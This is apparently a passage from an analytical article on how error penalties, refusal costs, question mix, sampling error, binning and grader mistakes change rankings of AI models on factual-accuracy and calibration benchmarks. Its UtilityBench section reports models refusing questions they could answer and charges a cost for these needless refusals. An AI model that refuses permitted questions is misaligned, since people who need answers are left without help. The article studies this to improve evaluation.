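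D's perfect Brier score covers only 30 questions. Suppose D also had to name a day for the other 70, gave each answer 30% confidence, and was right 30% of the time. Its Brier score over all 100 questions would be 0.15, and C would rank first with 0.01.

None of the scores in the table measures how far a wrong answer is from the correct day. If A's 40 wrong answers each missed by one day and B's 30 each missed by ten years, every figure would stay the same. The average error would be 0.4 days for A and about three years for B, so a score based on distance would put A far ahead.

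### Who sets the penalty and the value of detail

With an error penalty of k, B's utility is 0.70 − 0.30k and D's is always 0.30, so B leads D when k is below 4/3. At k = 4/3, answering raises expected utility only when a system's confidence is above 57%. A tester who wants systems to answer once they are 55% confident would therefore rank B first, while one who wants them to wait until they are 60% confident would rank D first.

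The number of points given for a correct century can also change which system ranks first. InFact's points depend on an answer's place in the list of levels, so if the levels are day, month, year, decade and century, a correct century earns 0.45. With an error penalty of 1, C then scores 0.43, ahead of B's 0.40.

These scores also treat declining as free, which it isn't for someone who needs an answer and has to look elsewhere. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, charge a model 2 points for declining a question it had enough information to answer. If a wrong answer costs L points and a needless refusal costs R, answering pays when the chance of being right is at least

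(L − R) / (1 + L)

For L = 5, deducting 2 points for a refusal lowers this threshold from 83% to 50%. The same deduction would move D from first to last in the invented comparison, because D would lose 140 points for its 70 refusals and its average would fall to −1.10. With this deduction and an error penalty of 3, C would lead.

UtilityBench also gives each question its own penalty for a wrong answer, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a slip in practice algebra. Language models compare four questions at a time and pick the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences, and a statistical model turns these choices into a scale. Lei and colleagues checked part of the scale against human judgments. But such comparisons can only establish which mistakes are worse than others, so somebody still has to decide how many right answers make up for the worst mistake.

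A test of commercial products shows how much can depend on the definition of an error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three systems that answer from a supplied set of documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. They asked 1,000 factual questions three times each and set the error penalty at 4.

| System | Accuracy | Declined | Score with penalty of 4 |
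|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI's | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai's | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

The penalty moves OpenAI's system ahead of Google's, and Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's leads at every penalty from 1 to 9. But the documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. Because the systems are supposed to rely on the documents, the researchers count any answer to those questions as wrong, even if it is true. Google's system gave 33 such true answers over the three runs and OpenAI's gave 6. If these answers counted as right, the published figures imply that Google's system would lead at any penalty below about 2. The stricter rule would probably suit a company that wants answers only from its own files, but not someone who just wants the truth.

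Rankings change more when systems differ more in how often they make things up. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scores AI agents on financial questions with a marking guide, then subtracts points for false claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the agent software Pi, lost 7.6 points and fell from first to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, lost 0.3 points and rose from fifth to first.

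On some tests, how refusals are scored barely affects the ranking. Models declined an average of only 2.3% of the questions on the hallucination test in *SSP-Bench* (2026). The paper ranked the models once with refusals counted as non-hallucinations and once with refusals left out. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93, where 1 means the same order.

A proper score such as the Brier score doesn't require choosing a single penalty, because it averages over many. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the Brier score equals the expected loss of someone who acts on the stated probabilities, if every balance between the harms of the two kinds of mistake is equally likely. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), the logarithmic score gives more weight to extreme cases, where one mistake is far worse than the other. The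 Brier score is of little use to a hospital that acts only above 95% confidence, because it gives a threshold of 30% just as much weight.

### The mix of questions

Adding easy questions can reverse a calibration ranking even if no system changes its behaviour. Suppose the tester adds 100 questions about very famous people, and A and B answer them all correctly while stating their usual confidence of 60% and 95%. A is now right 80% of the time and B 85%. A's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, while B's falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

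UtilityBench shows how strongly the mix of questions can affect real rankings. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer, and the other half should be refused because they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models without extended reasoning. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages a model's utility over different limits on how many of its answers to keep.

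| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first of the 20 models on answerable questions but 14th on utility, while Gemini 3.6 Flash ranks tenth on answerable questions and first on utility. Lei and colleagues use such differences to argue that tests should account for how serious each error is. However, a plain average of the two percentages, which ignores seriousness, would still put Gemini 3.6 Flash second and GPT-5.6 Sol 19th. So most of this reversal comes from including so many questions that call for a refusal.

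Unanswerable questions are probably a much smaller share of what people ask in ordinary use. Based on the same figures, GPT-5.6 Sol would respond correctly more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash if fewer than about 31% of questions called for a refusal.

The mix of questions also affects whether reasoning seems to help. When Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the share of answerable questions it got right rose from 60% to 74%, but it refused 58% of the questions it should have refused, down from 82%. Its utility score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. On a test with only answerable questions, reasoning would have looked like a clear improvement.

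Subject matter has a similar effect. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall in Jackson and colleagues' first AA-Omniscience results but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so more questions on those subjects would probably have raised its rank. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on unknowable ones. A test with more unknowable questions would probably have made it look better calibrated.

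### Sampling error and bins

The four systems would get different scores on another 100 questions of the same kind. With an error penalty of 1, B leads D by 0.10. The standard error of that lead is about 0.10 if their successes are unrelated, and about 0.08 if B also knows every day that D knows, so B could easily have ranked below D.

D's perfect record also doesn't show that it is always right, because a system that is right 95% of the time would get 30 out of 30 about one time in five. If D were such a system, it would still rank first with a penalty of 3, with a long-run utility of 0.24, but its stated confidence of 100% would be too high.

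Real leaderboards often can't separate the leading models either. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much each model's rank on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, might vary by chance. It puts 13 models in the leading group. The two models tied for ninth could plausibly rank anywhere from fifth to 21st. The leader's score also tends to be too high, since a model that finishes first has probably had some luck.

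A different set of questions could change a model's score, and repeating the same questions doesn't measure this error. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the index barely changed, which shows only that a model's replies are stable. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of Claude 4.1 Opus's index of 4.8 is about 1 point.

Calibration error is also almost always above zero by chance, even for a well-calibrated system. If A's true success rate is exactly 60%, it will usually get slightly more or fewer than 60 of 100 questions right, and its measured error will average about 4 percentage points. If a perfectly calibrated system spreads 100 answers evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only ten answers and the average error is about 10 points. With 1,000 answers, the average error falls to about 3 points.

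ffrench-Constant and colleagues sorted answers to 200 questions into ten bins. Some of their human volunteer's calibration error of 0.053 is therefore probably chance, and it is weak evidence of any miscalibration.

The number of bins also affects calibration error, especially when a model uses only a few confidence values. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 mostly stated values such as 90%, 95% and 100%. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the model's calibration error differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. A difference of that size would turn an error of 0.100 into 0.113, which could change the ranking only if two models had similar errors.

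Researchers choose the bins in several ways. The method in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also tries bins that hold equal numbers of answers, and reports 95% intervals. Along with the calibration error, Müller and colleagues publish plots of how a model's confidences are spread. A plot of A's answers would show a single point at 60%, making it clear that A's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

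### Mistakes by the grader

A strict grader can make a calibrated system look overconfident. Suppose B was really right 95 times, but the grader rejected 25 of those answers over formatting, such as "March 14, 1879" where the answer key had "14 March 1879". B would be perfectly calibrated. If the grader rejected the same share of A's right answers, A would have been right about 81 times and would be underconfident.

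In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer trivia questions and state their confidence. They graded the answers by exact match with the answer key, then used those grades to choose whether to keep the stated confidence, correct it with a fitted formula or replace it with a constant. On 141 new answers, also graded by exact match, the chosen versions had a Brier score 0.239 lower (better) than the stated confidence. When people graded the same answers, the chosen versions scored 0.103 higher (worse).

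Exact matching marked 48 of the 115 correct answers wrong and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Each mistake favours the less confident version. In one case, the model stated 100% confidence in a correct answer and the corrected version gave 72%. If the answer is marked wrong, their Brier scores are 1.00 and 0.52, so the correction looks much better. If it is marked right, the scores are 0 and 0.08, so the uncorrected version does slightly better.

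If a program accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, then out of every 100 answers, it would reject 57 more correct ones and only 8 more wrong ones with the chosen versions. On a second set of questions, the human judgments again favoured the stated confidence, but by only 0.017, which could be chance.

Language models grade answers better than exact matching does, but they are also too strict when given only the answer key. Feng and colleagues built a grader that also looks up facts on Wikipedia, searching with only the question so that the answer can't influence the search. Its average error on correct answers was 0.08, compared with 0.16–0.20 for language models given only the key. On wrong answers, its average error was 0.07, no better than that of the language models.

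Graders can agree closely on short answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. But most of their disagreements were over answers that Gemini had labelled partial or "other", which the study then left out. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues ran the same graders twice, labels such as "partial" and "coarser" were among the least repeatable. A score that gives credit for a correct century or a nearly correct answer therefore relies on some of the judgments that graders make least consistently.

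Small corrections can change a close ranking. After checking their place-name results, Ellinger and Groh made 417 corrections, which affected 442 responses. Gemma had scored higher on places with training than without it, but after the corrections it scored slightly lower with training.

Faults in the software around a grader can do more damage. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the program meant to recognise refusals was failing without warning, and that its fallback would have marked every refusal as wrong. With an error penalty of 1, a fault like that would lower D's utility from 0.30 to −0.40 and put D last.

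### One combined number or several measures

If testers publish only separate measures, developers can cite whichever one makes their system look best. Three of the four invented systems rank first alone on at least one measure, and the fourth, A, ties for first on calibration. A combined score fixed in advance prevents this, but it uses a single penalty and a single value for detail even though readers have different needs.

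The better solution is for testers to publish the counts behind the scores. They could give the number of right and wrong answers for each level of detail and each stated confidence, and the number of questions the system declined. This would take only one line for each of the four systems, and readers could use it to work out every figure in the first table. Measuring near misses would also require the size of each error.

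Readers can compare some systems from the counts alone, without agreeing on a penalty. B names more right days than A and fewer wrong ones, so B is better at every penalty for someone who uses all the answers and treats all wrong days alike. The choice between B and D depends on the penalty, but the reader only has to decide whether it is above or below 4/3.

Using stated confidence to decide which answers to accept can reverse the order of A and B. With an error penalty of 3, accepting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Someone who believes the stated figures rejects all of A's answers and scores 0, but accepts all of B's and averages −0.20. Someone who has seen the counts can correct for this by treating B's 95% as 70%, as long as the new questions are similar to the old ones.

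Counts from one test can't show how a system would behave under a different penalty. System A could decline every question if it knew a wrong answer would lose three points. This is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models mostly kept answering as the penalty rose, and they scored consistently worse than if they had followed their own stated confidence.

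Training can make a model more cautious, but the right amount of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with different error penalties, then scored each model at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The best model at each penalty was usually one trained at or near it, and no model was best at every penalty. Reporting results at several penalties would let readers find the model that suits the penalty they care about.
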